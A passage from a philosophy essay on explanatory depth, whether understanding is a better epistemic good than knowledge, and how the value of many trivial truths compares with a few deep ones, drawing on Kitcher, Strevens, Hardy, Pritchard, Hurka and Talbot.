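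Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, instead counts patterns of argument. Newton's joining of falling bodies and planetary orbits is an example. A stone near the ground falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall only 1/3,600 as far in a second, or about 1.4 millimetres. Its orbit bends away from a straight line by that amount each second. We use the same pattern for both bodies: find the force, set it equal to mass times acceleration, and work out the motion. Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, describes how Newton widened his claims in stages. He first showed that planets and moons obey the inverse-square rule. Using pendulums containing materials such as gold, glass and wheat, he showed that weight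 is proportional to mass on Earth, then extended both results to all bodies.

For Kitcher, the best set of explanations yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that only very similar arguments fit them. Otherwise the single pattern "*p*, therefore *p*" would unify every truth we accept by deriving each one from itself. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing these three features against one another, and he allows that there may sometimes be no definite answer about which set is best. But he thinks rough comparisons are enough for the cases that arise in actual science.

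Ducheyne objects that Newton explained things by finding their causes, not by reusing a pattern. At the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water stayed still on certain days. Newton supposed that two equal tides reached the harbour by different channels, six hours apart, so that one's high water cancelled the other's low water. Other harbours need different suppositions. This is a good reason to think a single explanation can succeed without unifying anything. But unification may still add something, since Newton traced the tides at every harbour to the same force that holds the Moon in its orbit.

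Hitchcock and Woodward raise a more serious problem. Suppose someone says that a man failed to become pregnant because he took birth control pills. Kitcher rejects this explanation because citing the man's sex gives a more unified system. But Galileo's law is also less unifying than Newton's, so by the same reasoning it would fail to explain the stone's fall at all, rather than explain it shallowly. A theory that values deeper knowledge more needs explanations to differ in depth, but Kitcher's way of excluding bad explanations seems to rule out such differences.

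A similar problem concerns the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, even though we can calculate either from the other. In *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, Barnes argues that unification cannot account for this asymmetry. The best response to both problems is probably to use causes or dependence to determine what explains what, and to use unification only to compare the explanations that remain.

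### Leaving out what makes no difference

Michael Strevens set out a third account in his 2008 book *Depth*. In a short summary of the book, also titled *Depth*, Strevens (2011) says that a good explanation includes only the causes that make a difference to whether the outcome occurs. To find them, we start with a detailed causal story that guarantees the outcome, then remove or weaken each part as far as we can while the story still guarantees it. If a rock breaks a window, we remove the rock's colour and replace its exact weight and speed with the claim that it was heavy and fast enough.

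We may weaken the story only so far. A sonic boom can also break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom hit it" is not a better explanation than "a rock hit it". Strevens therefore requires the causal processes an explanation covers to be close to one another in terms of basic physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raises the worry that physics may not provide a principled way to judge this closeness.

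The procedure can reverse Hitchcock and Woodward's ranking of the two gas laws. If we want to know why doubling the volume of a thin gas roughly halves its pressure, the size and attraction of the molecules make no difference, so we should remove *a* and *b* from the van der Waals equation. Strevens adds that treating molecules as infinitely small, though false, helps convey that their size doesn't matter here. But if we want to know why the squeezed carbon dioxide has a pressure of 67 atmospheres and not 123, we need both *a* and *b*. So on this account, how good an explanation is depends on exactly what we are trying to explain.

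Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, also counts abstraction as a kind of depth, but doesn't tie it to difference-making. He accepts that the fundamental laws hold under the widest range of changes, so if only range mattered, an explanation from fundamental physics would always be the deepest. He finds this implausible. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, likewise doubts that the early versions of Hitchcock and Woodward's view can ever rank a higher-level explanation above a physical one.

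Weslake's solution is to compare whole explanations, not just their laws. We could explain the pressure of a mole of gas by tracing all 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules from their starting positions. The laws in this explanation apply to everything, but the explanation as a whole applies only to a gas whose molecules start in exactly those positions. An explanation that uses the ideal gas law is more abstract, because it applies to any arrangement with the same temperature and volume, and would apply even if different laws governed the molecules. Weslake ranks one explanation above another only when it applies in every case where the other does and in some further cases, so many pairs have no ranking. He offers no numerical measure of abstraction.

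### Hardy on serious theorems

Scientific explanations are so often useful that it is hard to tell whether we admire them for their depth or their usefulness. Pure mathematics is a better test. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, Hardy (1940) asks what makes a theorem serious and rules out its practical consequences. I. Bernard Cohen, in a 1942 review collected in MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology*, summarizes Hardy as holding that chess and group theory differ in seriousness and significance, not in how much we can apply them.

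Hardy notes that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He does not consider this theorem serious, because it does not lead to further mathematics. He contrasts it with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the Greek proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. A serious theorem connects significant ideas, which Hardy thinks need both generality and depth. An idea is general if it figures in many mathematical constructions. But generality alone is not enough, he warns, because a property that too many things share is dull.

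He finds depth harder to define. He pictures mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ideas lower down. The idea of an irrational number lies below that of a whole number, so the theorem about the square root of 2 is deeper than Euclid's. Deep ideas are usually harder to grasp, but depth is not the same as difficulty, since some shallow theorems are very hard to prove.

One problem is that a theorem's depth may then vary with its proof. The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes below any large number. Hardy called it deep because its proof used the most powerful methods of the theory of functions. Davis (2015) notes in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth* that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later found a proof that doesn't use these methods. We could say that the theorem was never as deep as Hardy thought, or that depth belongs to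 proofs. *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015) takes something like the second view, arguing that one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it better explains why the theorem holds. Arana observes in *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* that there is still no widely accepted account of mathematical depth.

Hardy's examples still support the claim that people prize depth for more than its practical use, but they don't rule out that people prize it partly for its use within mathematics. A theorem about primes, unlike the fact about 8712, helps mathematicians prove other theorems, so part of what we admire in a serious theorem may be the further knowledge it makes possible.

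### A fundamental law and a turbine

Suppose that a steam turbine delivers 630 kilowatts and we want to know why. The steam swirls as it reaches the blades, and the blades take its swirl away. An engineer might use the model

power = *η* × *m* × *u* × *c*

where *m* is the mass of steam flowing through each second, *u* is the speed of the blades, and *c* is how much they reduce the steam's swirling speed. The efficiency *η* is a measured fraction that allows for losses such as friction and leakage. With 10 kilograms a second, speeds of 200 and 350 metres a second, and an efficiency of 0.9, the power is 630,000 watts. The rival explanation applies Newton's laws, which we can treat as fundamental here, to every molecule of steam and metal.

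If an explanation's depth is the range of conditions over which it holds, Newton's laws are deeper than the engineer's model. The engineer can predict the effect of a little more steam, but the efficiency of 0.9 holds only near the conditions under which it was measured. If the steam came in at a very different angle, it would break away from the blades and the model would fail, whereas the laws of motion would still hold. Under normal conditions, though, the model may well be more accurate than any calculation people could complete from the laws. Hitchcock and Woodward recognize that accuracy and depth can conflict.

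Newton's laws are more economical if we consider science as a whole, as Friedman and Kitcher do, because the same pattern of argument covers turbines, tides and planets. Apart from the measured efficiency, the engineer's formula follows from Newton's laws, so adding it as a separate pattern would bring few new conclusions. But the formula is a more economical explanation of this one turbine's power. It needs four numbers, while the molecular explanation needs the positions and speeds of more than 10<sup>26</sup> molecules for each second of steam.

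If depth is abstraction, the model is deeper. As long as the four numbers stay the same, neither the exact path of each molecule nor the choice of steel or titanium for the blades makes a difference to whether the turbine delivers about 630 kilowatts. Strevens would probably accept an explanation that covers both metals, since he already treats wings of different materials as physically similar enough. But he would also want an explanation of the number 0.9, because it stands for friction and leaks that the model doesn't explain. If the question were why one blade cracked where it did, the grain of the metal would make a difference and the model wouldn't help.

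These rankings are compatible because each is based on a different merit. The claim that "physics is deeper than engineering" is therefore incomplete until we say which merit we mean.

### From a better explanation to better knowledge

Even a complete account of depth would show only what makes an explanation good as an explanation. To conclude that depth has intrinsic value, we need the further claim that knowing a deep explanation is better in itself than knowing a shallow one.

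We have other reasons to prize deep explanations, including the pleasure of finding them. A theory's unifying power may also be a reason to believe it. Myrvold uses Newton's inference to the inverse-square law to illustrate a probabilistic account of unification's value to an inquirer. But if unifying power matters as evidence for a theory, it no longer matters in that way once we know that both of the theories we are comparing are true. Deep explanations can also help us control outcomes, because someone who knows what an outcome depends on can often change it. Imbert (2013) argues that an account that includes irrelevant facts can be less explanatory and still help people control a system.

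To set these reasons aside, imagine again someone who will die within the hour. She knows that stones fall 4.9 metres in their first second. She can learn either Newton's formula for how this distance depends on the Earth's mass and radius or the results of a hundred more drops, and she would be as certain of one as the other and enjoy it as much. I expect most people to think the formula is better. But it also covers more of the world than a hundred drops do, so they may be judging breadth rather than depth. A cleaner test would compare a deep account of a circuit in one species of snail with a shallow rule that holds for every animal, and it is much less clear which people would think better.

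Strevens's account raises the difficulty that leaving out the colour of the rock improves the explanation of the broken window, but forgetting the colour would hardly improve anyone's knowledge. Knowing that the colour made no difference does seem worthwhile, and a person can know that while still remembering the colour. If so, abstraction adds value by adding a truth about what matters to the outcome, not by reducing what a person knows. The same reasoning applies to the fiction of infinitely small molecules, which no one can know because it is false.

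A deep explanation can also have a trivial subject. A physicist could trace the distance between two grains of sand back to fundamental laws. This explanation might be as deep as her explanation of the tides, but it seems much less worth having. A defender of depth can reply that nearly all the value lies in knowing the laws, and that applying them to the sand adds very little. But depth alone can't explain why applying them to the tides adds more, because the two explanations may be equally deep.

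An explanation in an unread book is as deep as the same explanation in a physicist's mind. But the unread book doesn't seem to make the world better in itself, so if depth adds intrinsic value, it must do so through someone's understanding of the explanation.

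## Whether understanding is a better good than knowledge

A reader can believe every sentence of a deep explanation without understanding it. If depth adds intrinsic value only through someone's understanding, we need to know what this reader lacks. It may be more knowledge or a different and better good. Several epistemologists now think it is a different and better good. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, points out that this view has old roots, since many scholars think *episteme*, the Greek word behind "epistemology", is closer in meaning to "understanding" than to "knowledge".

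### What grasping adds

Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, distinguish three kinds of understanding. Understanding *that* the train leaves at four is hardly different from knowing it. Understanding *why* is about a particular fact or event, such as why a house burned down. Objectual understanding is about a whole subject, such as a period of history, a theory or a friend. The dispute about value concerns the last two.

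Grimm suggests comparing understanding why something happened with knowing that it happened because of a certain cause, since it would be unfair to compare just any piece of understanding with just any piece of knowledge. For example, few people would rank understanding why a feather fell this way rather than that above knowing that God exists, if he does.

A person can know what caused an event without understanding why it happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a fire expert tells a young boy that faulty wiring burned down his house. The expert is reliable, so the boy knows that the wiring caused the fire. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why his house burned down.

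Philosophers say that the boy fails to *grasp* the explanation. Grimm and Alison Hills both defend a common account on which grasping how one thing depends on another involves being able to answer "what if" questions. If a knee knocks a café table and coffee spills, an onlooker who grasps the cause can tell roughly what a gentler bump would have done. Hills adds other abilities, such as putting the explanation in one's own words and drawing conclusions from it. The account resembles Hitchcock and Woodward's view of depth, except that a person must be able to think through the range of changes.

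People can feel that they understand something without grasping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle when they do not. It is also unclear how much someone must grasp in order to understand. Bradford Skow denies that someone understands why litmus paper turned red if she knows only that it was in acid. But most of us think we understand why our eyes water when we chop onions, though few of us could describe the mechanism. The best way to accommodate both cases is probably to say that grasp comes in degrees, and that people who can't describe the mechanism still have a little grasp of why onions make their eyes water.

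### Kvanvig on luck and curiosity

In his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. As DePaul and Grimm (2007) explain in a review essay on the book, Kvanvig asks whether knowledge is worth more than any subset of its parts. A reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true, just as a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Kvanvig allows that justification and intellectual virtue do add value, but knowledge must also exclude the luck found in Gettier cases. Philosophers have tried to rule out this luck with ever more complicated conditions, and Kvanvig doubts that anyone has reason to care whether a belief satisfies them. He concludes that we can have everything that makes knowledge valuable without having knowledge itself.

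Kvanvig thinks understanding needs no such condition. A person understands if she grasps real connections among the pieces of information she has, however she got that information. In one of his examples, a woman reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, but her dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig holds that she can come to understand Comanche history this way.

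DePaul and Grimm reply with a football reporter who invents his stories. He writes that the United States beat Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud, and by chance this is exactly what happened. His trusting reader sees how a slip could let in a goal, but it seems wrong to say that she understands why Italy lost. They also question the step from a complicated definition to a worthless state. A correct analysis of something good need not look good to us, since it may use unfamiliar concepts. (A list of the molecules in a rose's scent isn't attractive either.)

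The reply about definitions seems right, and it removes much of the case against knowledge. The football example is less decisive, because people disagree about whether the reader understands. But if grasping connections is good in itself, it can be good whether or not understanding is compatible with luck.

Kvanvig also connects the value of understanding with curiosity, as in *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* (2013). As Grimm reconstructs the idea, understanding is valuable because it satisfies our natural desire to make sense of things. When the pieces of a puzzle come together, the desire is satisfied and we can properly stop inquiring.

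One problem is that a false theory can produce the same satisfaction. A believer in astrology may think he has made perfect sense of his life. Grimm answers that people want to make sense of the world, not merely to seem to, and that the believer ought to keep looking. He also suspects that the account has the explanation backwards, since we may want to understand because understanding is good. Other attempts to base significance on curiosity share this difficulty. Grimm still thinks there may be some value in making sense of one's own experience, even when one gets it wrong.

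### Pritchard on achievement

In work from around 2010, Pritchard located the value of understanding in what it takes to get it. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local for directions can learn where the Sears Tower is, but the credit for his true belief belongs mostly to the local. Understanding seems different, because nobody else can put the pieces together for you. Pritchard's argument has three steps:

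1. Strong cognitive achievements are valuable for their own sake. These are intellectual successes that come from a person's ability and involve either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability.
2. Understanding why something is so is always a strong cognitive achievement.
3. Knowledge need not be one.

The restriction to *strong* achievements excludes trivial successes such as looking out of the window at night and seeing that it is dark. It also makes the second step hard to defend. Carter and Gordon imagine Lauren, who wonders why her tumble-dryer has stopped and sees that it is unplugged. She understands why it stopped without difficulty or special talent. Working out why M-theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, requires eleven dimensions would be much harder. They also describe Forrest, a novice fire officer who is not very bright. He recognizes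 faulty wiring, which he learned about in his first days of training, and understands why a house burned down, although he could say little more about it.

Grimm also questions whether people always deserve the credit for what they understand. If a fire chief explains the cause of a fire to a homeowner who knows something about wiring, the homeowner may come to understand it. But the chief did the investigating, and the homeowner would have followed the explanation just as easily if the chief had wrongly blamed a cigarette. Pritchard could credit the homeowner with grasping the explanation and the chief with getting it right. But a patient teacher sometimes deserves most of the credit for the student's grasp too, as Socrates perhaps does when he leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof in the *Meno*.

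Xingming Hu disputes the first step. Six-year-old Peter works out with effort that 207 + 86 = 293, and a mathematician takes his word for it rather than do the sum herself. Only Peter has achieved something, but it is implausible that he is epistemically better off about the sum. Hu grants that the achievement may make Peter's life better, which matters because the question about the intrinsic value of knowledge is an ethical one. Still, the example suggests that the value lies in Peter's having worked out the answer, and it would be odd to say that his understanding of the sum is therefore better than hers.

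Carter and Gordon agree with Pritchard that understanding is special, but they attribute its special value to a rich understanding of a whole subject. In the impressive cases, they argue, the person who understands why something happened also has this richer understanding. An oncologist can explain the surprising results of a drug trial because she already understands lung cancer. A rich understanding covers a wide subject with many connected truths, lets a person answer many kinds of "what if" question, and makes new information easy to fit in. On their view, understanding *why* is distinctively valuable only when it has this background. Similarly, if the paperclip maker works out that a furnace cracked because it cooled too fast, this is worth more when the machine has a theory of heat than when it has only a rule about cooling.

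Their examples make it plausible that the background supplies most of the value, but they don't rule out that Lauren's understanding has some value of its own. Likewise, the examples of the sand and the telephone directories don't rule out that trivial truths have some value. Wayne Riggs takes the opposite view, that any understanding, even of a mundane subject, makes a person's intellectual life better. The subject also probably doesn't have to be wide. Hurka's ecologists understand a single pond, and the richness of their understanding comes from how its parts are connected.

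### Integration or more true beliefs

Georgi Gardiner argues against veritism, which implies that someone with a true belief on some matter has all the epistemic good there is to have on it. Gardiner thinks this is false because the belief may not fit with that person's other beliefs. In Gardiner's view, integration among beliefs has a value that does not come from their truth, and this is the special value of understanding.

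A veritist will answer that the connections are just more truths. The harbour master who connects the tides with the Moon believes that the Moon causes the tides, which the swimmer with a tide table may not believe.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm describe a case that seems to rule out this answer. An experienced fire investigator takes an apprentice to several burned buildings and explains everything she can about how the fires spread. The apprentice keeps asking why, until the investigator can only ask whether she doesn't see that this would happen. The apprentice believes everything she is told, yet she cannot work out the cause of a new and complicated fire. If the two women have the same beliefs but differ in how much they understand, true belief cannot explain the difference.

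Hu denies that they have the same beliefs. He argues that the apprentice can't believe that faulty wiring caused a fire unless she can rule out a few alternatives, such as that the colour of the wire caused it, so she already has some grasp. The investigator grasps something like a detailed map of how fires depend on their surroundings, and she believes that this map is accurate. The apprentice has only a rough map, so she can at most half-believe that the detailed one is right. Hu compares her to Daniel Dennett's example of a small child who says that her father is a doctor but has little idea what doctors do. On this view, the investigator's understanding is more valuable because she has more true beliefs.

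Hu argues that belief is what matters by imagining a sceptic who can apply the theory of fire perfectly but accepts none of it. She grasps how fires would depend on wiring if the theory were true, but she does not understand why any house burned down. Similarly, a mirror forms accurate images, but nobody thinks it is doing well epistemically.

This is good evidence that a grasp is not enough without belief, but not that the belief supplies the value. The investigator correctly believes that her detailed map is accurate, and the apprentice correctly believes the same of her rough one. Hu has to add that the investigator's belief is more significant, and the relevant difference between the two beliefs is how much each woman grasps. This does not refute veritism, but the grasp now determines how valuable the true belief is, much as significance did in Hu's general account.

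Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm propose a smaller change to veritism. They take accuracy to be the basic epistemic good and true belief to be one form of it. Grimm compares a student who accepts on her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration with one who can tell how changing the mass would change the acceleration. Both are right about the law, but the second student's thinking also matches how the quantities depend on one another. Their account explains the value of an accurate grasp without separating it from truth, so it is a better response to Gardiner than counting further beliefs. It leaves open whether integrating beliefs has any value when they are false, as the astrologer's are.

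### Hurka on the best kind of knowledge

These arguments may show that understanding is better than unconnected knowledge without showing that it is a separate good. In his second Uehiro lecture, Hurka (2024) suggests that philosophers who treat understanding as a separate good may be assuming that a body of knowledge can be worth no more than the sum of its parts. If a body of knowledge is an organic unity, its value can also depend on how its parts are related, and knowing how some truths explain others can make the whole better. Understanding is then the best form of knowledge, and its extra value is the value Hurka assigns to explanatory links in his scoring.

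Hurka and Gardiner agree that connections between beliefs add value beyond the truth of each belief, but they may differ about cases in which the connected beliefs are not knowledge. Suppose a library has eight books on a subject, seven of them full of errors, and a reader happens to pick the accurate one. Some philosophers say she can understand what she has read but does not know it, because she could so easily have picked another book. Hurka thinks whether to call her state understanding is a merely verbal question. Either way, he gives it some value, though less than he would if she had knowledge.

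That seems the right way to treat the dispute about luck. The question for intrinsic value is how much worse the lucky reader's state is, and we can't answer it by deciding what to call that state. But the principle of organic unities only allows a whole to be worth more than its parts. To show which wholes are worth more, Hurka has to rely on his appeal to rational powers and to matching the mind to the world.

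Hurka's account also needs the idea of grasping. The boy whose house burned down knows that the wiring explains the fire. If knowing this were enough to link the two facts, he would score as well as the expert. Hurka requires a person to have *used* one truth to explain another, which presumably excludes the boy, but only if using a truth means more than repeating "because of the wiring".

### Models that nobody believes

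Catherine Elgin argues that understanding does not have to consist of truths. Scientists rely on idealizations, descriptions they know to be false, such as those of frictionless planes and perfectly rational buyers. If knowledge requires truth and idealizations still give us understanding, then understanding can't simply be a form of knowledge. Elgin compares an idealization to a paint sample that is slightly off the colour it stands for but can still show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like.

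The textbook formula for a pendulum is a simple example. A pendulum of length *L* takes the time

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

to swing across and back, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula treats the string as weightless, the air as absent and the swing as vanishingly small, so it is not exactly true of any real pendulum. For a length of one metre it gives about 2.01 seconds. If the pendulum swings out to 20 degrees on each side, the true time is longer by about 0.8 percent, even without air, and at 90 degrees it is longer by about 18 percent. Yet someone who grasps the formula understands a good deal about pendulums, including why making one four times as long roughly doubles the time.

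A physicist who knows that the formula is false understands pendulums better than a student who believes it is exactly true, partly because she knows where it is nearly right and where it fails. This supports the view that understanding is tied to truth. Hu says that the physicist believes a truth, namely that the model is accurate enough. Strevens treats the false assumptions as marking what makes no difference to the outcome. Pritchard, in a reply to Elgin, grants that understanding a subject might involve some false beliefs but still holds that truth is the fundamental epistemic good. He no longer sees a conflict between veritism and the pursuit of understanding. *Understanding and veritism* argues that veritism, properly understood, explains why exemplary inquirers seek understanding.

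Elgin's examples keep some of their force. The belief that the formula is accurate enough for small swings is true, but it does not by itself explain anything about pendulums. The physicist explains them using a model she does not believe. An engineer who treats a beam as perfectly elastic does the same. Angela Potochnik adds that the systems scientists study are often too complex for any model to capture fully, so scientists may have to choose between understanding a system through a partly false model and hardly understanding it at all.

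So idealizations count against the view that the value of understanding is the value of a list of true sentences. They are much less of a problem for the view that the basic good is accuracy, because a false model can accurately represent how one quantity depends on another. Hurka could credit the physicist with knowing these approximate dependences, rather than giving her the reduced credit he gives for justified false beliefs, because she doesn't believe the model's false parts.

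### Two people with the same notebook

Suppose two people have memorized the same notebook about railways. It records that steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, that a certain rail is 25 metres long, that builders leave gaps between such rails, and that rails without gaps can buckle in hot weather. Every sentence is true, and both people have it on good authority. But only one of them can work out that the rail will grow by 9 millimetres if it warms by 30 degrees, see why the gaps are there, and tell what would change if the rails were twice as long.

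We might try to help the second person by adding sentences to his notebook. He could learn that the rail grows by 9 millimetres, and then that this follows from the other figures. Grimm uses a dialogue by Lewis Carroll to show why this need not work. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The Tortoise grants that if the premises are true the conclusion must be, and lets Achilles write this down as another premise. Achilles keeps adding premises of this kind, but however many the Tortoise grants, he still doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

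Most people will think the first person's state is better, largely because she could help to build a railway. That advantage disappears if both people will die within the hour. Her ability to answer questions that nobody will ask then seems to matter less than the fact that she now sees how heat, length and gaps are connected. The ability may be valuable in itself mainly because it is part of seeing that connection, or it may only be evidence that she sees it.

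Each of the accounts can rank her above the second person. Only she has settled a question by putting the pieces together, which is what Kvanvig values, and Gardiner can point to how well her beliefs are integrated. If the calculation is hard enough for her, it is also an achievement in Pritchard's sense. On Hurka's account, she has used some truths to explain others. Hu can say that the second person accepts the sentences without fully believing what they mean, which is plausible if he cannot answer any questions about them. But if he can answer a few, he has some grasp of them, and it differs from hers only in degree.

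The comparison gives good support to the claim that understanding is better than disconnected knowledge, but little to the claim that it is a different good, since Hurka's view explains the same judgement with fewer basic values. The comparison also means that we can't evaluate the paperclip maker's knowledge from a printout. Two such machines could store the same laws and the same trillions of readings, while only one of them connected the readings with the laws. Only that one could have the further value of understanding, assuming that a machine can grasp anything.

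## Adding up many small truths and a few deep ones

Suppose that knowing a deep truth, such as a law of motion, is worth 1,000 units in itself, and that knowing a trivial one, such as the distance between two grains of sand, is worth 0.001. The law is then a million times as valuable as the distance. But if values simply add up, a million distances are worth as much as the law, and a million and one are worth more. A science with 10,000 such laws would be worth 10 million units, and so would an archive of ten billion distances. With any other finite ratio, a large enough archive would still match the science.

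Most people who think some truths are deeper than others will find this conclusion hard to accept. To avoid it, they have to deny either that trivial truths have value or that values add up in this way.

### The repugnant conclusion for belief

Derek Parfit found a similar result in population ethics, the study of the ethical issues that arise when our actions can change who will come into existence (Greaves and Ord, 2017, *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*). Suppose that ten billion people all have excellent lives. If we rank populations by total well-being, some much larger population is better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

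Talbot, in *Repugnant Accuracy*, discusses a version of this problem for belief, which Jennifer Carr had pointed out. Suppose one mind is almost certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. Another has only faintly accurate credences (degrees of confidence between 0 and 1) about whether there is a particle at various points in space and time, such as a credence of 0.501 where there is one. If every accurate credence has some value and the values add up, the second mind is better than the first, provided it has enough credences. Talbot thinks this is obviously false, even if we replace human wisdom with elegant theorems that nobody can use.

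The second mind's topics are dull, and it is hardly confident about any of them. An archivist who is certain of a trillion distances between grains of sand has only the first defect. Talbot's own solution also concerns only the dullness. He would find it tolerable if a vast number of weakly held but accurate opinions on worthwhile topics turned out to be better than near certainty about a few.

Talbot reports that Richard Pettigrew accepts the conclusion because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. Some ethicists accept Parfit's original conclusion for the same reason. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) adds that opposition to Parfit's conclusion rests on a bare intuition, which several distorting factors may influence. One possible factor is that nobody can picture a trillion of anything. When we try to imagine the archive, we probably imagine a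 dull list of a few pages and judge that instead. We therefore have reason to trust the intuition less, but not to give it up, because the millionth distance seems no more worth knowing than the tenth.

Talbot replies that epistemologists can avoid the conclusion in a way that ethicists cannot. It would be outrageous to say that some people's lives, however good for them, add nothing to the value of the world. But many people thought that some truths are hardly worth knowing before they had heard of the repugnant conclusion. He also compares accepting the conclusion to inventing a measure of how long people spend watching paint dry. Showing that the larger archive has more of something does not show that it has more of anything good.

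### A threshold

The simplest solution is to say that truths below some level of significance have no value. If the threshold is 1 unit, the distances between grains of sand have no value, and no archive of them can be as valuable as a law.

Hurka objects that many truths just below the line then count for less than one truth just above it. A trillion truths that would otherwise be worth 0.99 units each count for nothing, while a single truth worth 1.01 keeps its full value. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in significance could matter so much.

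We could remove the jump by counting only the amount by which a truth's value exceeds the line. A truth worth 1.01 would then count for 0.01, and a law worth 1,000 would count for 999. But 99,900 truths worth 1.01 would together equal the law, so the original problem returns for truths just above the line, wherever we draw it.

Another kind of threshold applies to accuracy, and credences that fall below it have negative value rather than none. Talbot considers the view that a credence has positive value only if it is within a tenth of the truth. Suppose a credence's value is its closeness to the truth minus 0.9. A credence of 0.89 in a truth then has a value of −0.01, and certainty in a falsehood has a value of −0.9. Forming 91 credences of 0.89 in truths would therefore do more harm to someone's stock of beliefs than becoming certain of one falsehood, which seems clearly wrong.

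### Strict priority for deep truths

Talbot proposes that accurate credences on boring topics have either no value or only infinitesimal value. An infinitesimal value is greater than zero, but no finite number of them adds up to an ordinary value. We can picture this by giving each body of knowledge two scores, one for interesting truths and one for boring ones, and comparing the second scores only when the first are tied. The archive of distances is then better than an empty mind but worse than a mind that knows a single law. Infinitesimal value also makes it easier to explain why omniscience is an ideal, since someone who knew everything except the boring truths would still lack something of value.

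Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, uses "superiority" for a more general relation, in which some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another. Superiority is weaker than Talbot's priority because it allows an archive to be better than one law, as long as no archive is better than a whole science.

One argument against strict priority does not depend on units or addition. Brian Hedden introduces the problem with Parfit's spectrum of populations from A to Z, in which each population is much larger than the one before and its members are only slightly worse off. Each population seems better than the one before, but if each is, then Z, where lives are barely worth living, is better than A.

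We can build the same spectrum out of truths by replacing one law with a great many truths that are each one percent less significant, then replacing those with many more that are another one percent less significant, and so on. On the scale above, we reach truths as trivial as the distances after about 1,375 steps. If each replacement improves what a person knows, the last collection is better than the law. A defender of strict priority has to say that at some step, no number of truths could make up for a one percent loss in significance. This is Hurka's objection to thresholds, with infinitesimal value in place of zero value.

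The defender might look for a natural break in the spectrum, such as the one between truths that explain something and truths that explain nothing. But this puts the line very low. Someone who knew that a horse lost its shoe for want of a nail would have better knowledge than someone who knew any number of unconnected facts. If we put the line higher, say at truths that explain a thousand others, it no longer marks a difference in kind. Talbot leaves open whether the boundary between interesting and boring topics is sharp or vague. A vague boundary would make it hard to tell where the numbers stop mattering, but they would still have to stop mattering somewhere.

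Strict priority also has odd results when an inquirer is unsure what she will learn. Suppose she can either learn the contents of the whole archive for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of learning a law. If she multiplies values by probabilities in the usual way, the chance is worth a millionth of a unit, which is still more than any infinitesimal. So she should take the gamble, however small the chance becomes. A defender can answer that this is a problem about how to take risks, not about what knowledge is worth. That is partly right, since other theories of value also have trouble with tiny chances of great goods. But here the contents of the archive are all she can realistically expect to learn, and strict priority implies that she should always pass them up.

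### Value that shrinks with repetition

Trivial truths could have ordinary value without adding up to much if, as in the example of the furnace temperatures, value halved with each further truth of the same kind. If the first is worth *v* units, the total after *n* truths is

*v* + *v*/2 + *v*/4 + … = 2*v*(1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>)

which never exceeds 2*v*. If the first distance is worth 0.001 units, all the distances in the universe are together worth less than 0.002, and a single law outranks them easily.

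A varied archive could still be worth more than the law, but only if it contained more than 500,000 kinds of trivial truth. So the limit again depends on how we sort truths into kinds. If there are a million kinds, no archive of trivial truths can be worth more than 2,000 units, and three laws of different kinds are together worth more than any such archive. This is superiority in Barrington's sense, and it doesn't require infinitesimals.

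It matters how fast the value shrinks. If the second truth were worth a half of the first, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, the total would grow ever more slowly but without limit. The distances would eventually outweigh the law, although this would take a number of them more than 434,000 digits long. Halving avoids this, but it makes a catalogue of a million stars worth practically no more than a catalogue of twenty, because the later entries together add less than a millionth of what the first twenty do. Halving also applies to laws of the same kind, so if all the laws of mechanics belonged to one kind, the eleventh would be worth less than one unit instead of 1,000. To avoid this, we would have to treat each law as a kind of its own or make the value of deep truths shrink more slowly, and either choice needs a justification.

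Talbot rejects the view that every credence contributes less value as the whole set grows, because on that view good additions can make the set worse. Under one invented rule, for example, a set's value is the average value of its members multiplied by 2(1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>), where *n* is the number of members. Ten beliefs worth 1 unit each then have a value of about 2.00. Adding ten true beliefs worth 0.1 each lowers the value to 1.10. Adding one false belief worth −1 instead lowers it only to 1.64, so acquiring the false belief would be better than acquiring the ten true ones.

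As an alternative, he considers reducing only the value of each new credence as it arrives. But then someone who learned the trivial truths before learning all of human wisdom would gain less from the wisdom than someone who learned it first, which he also finds clearly false.

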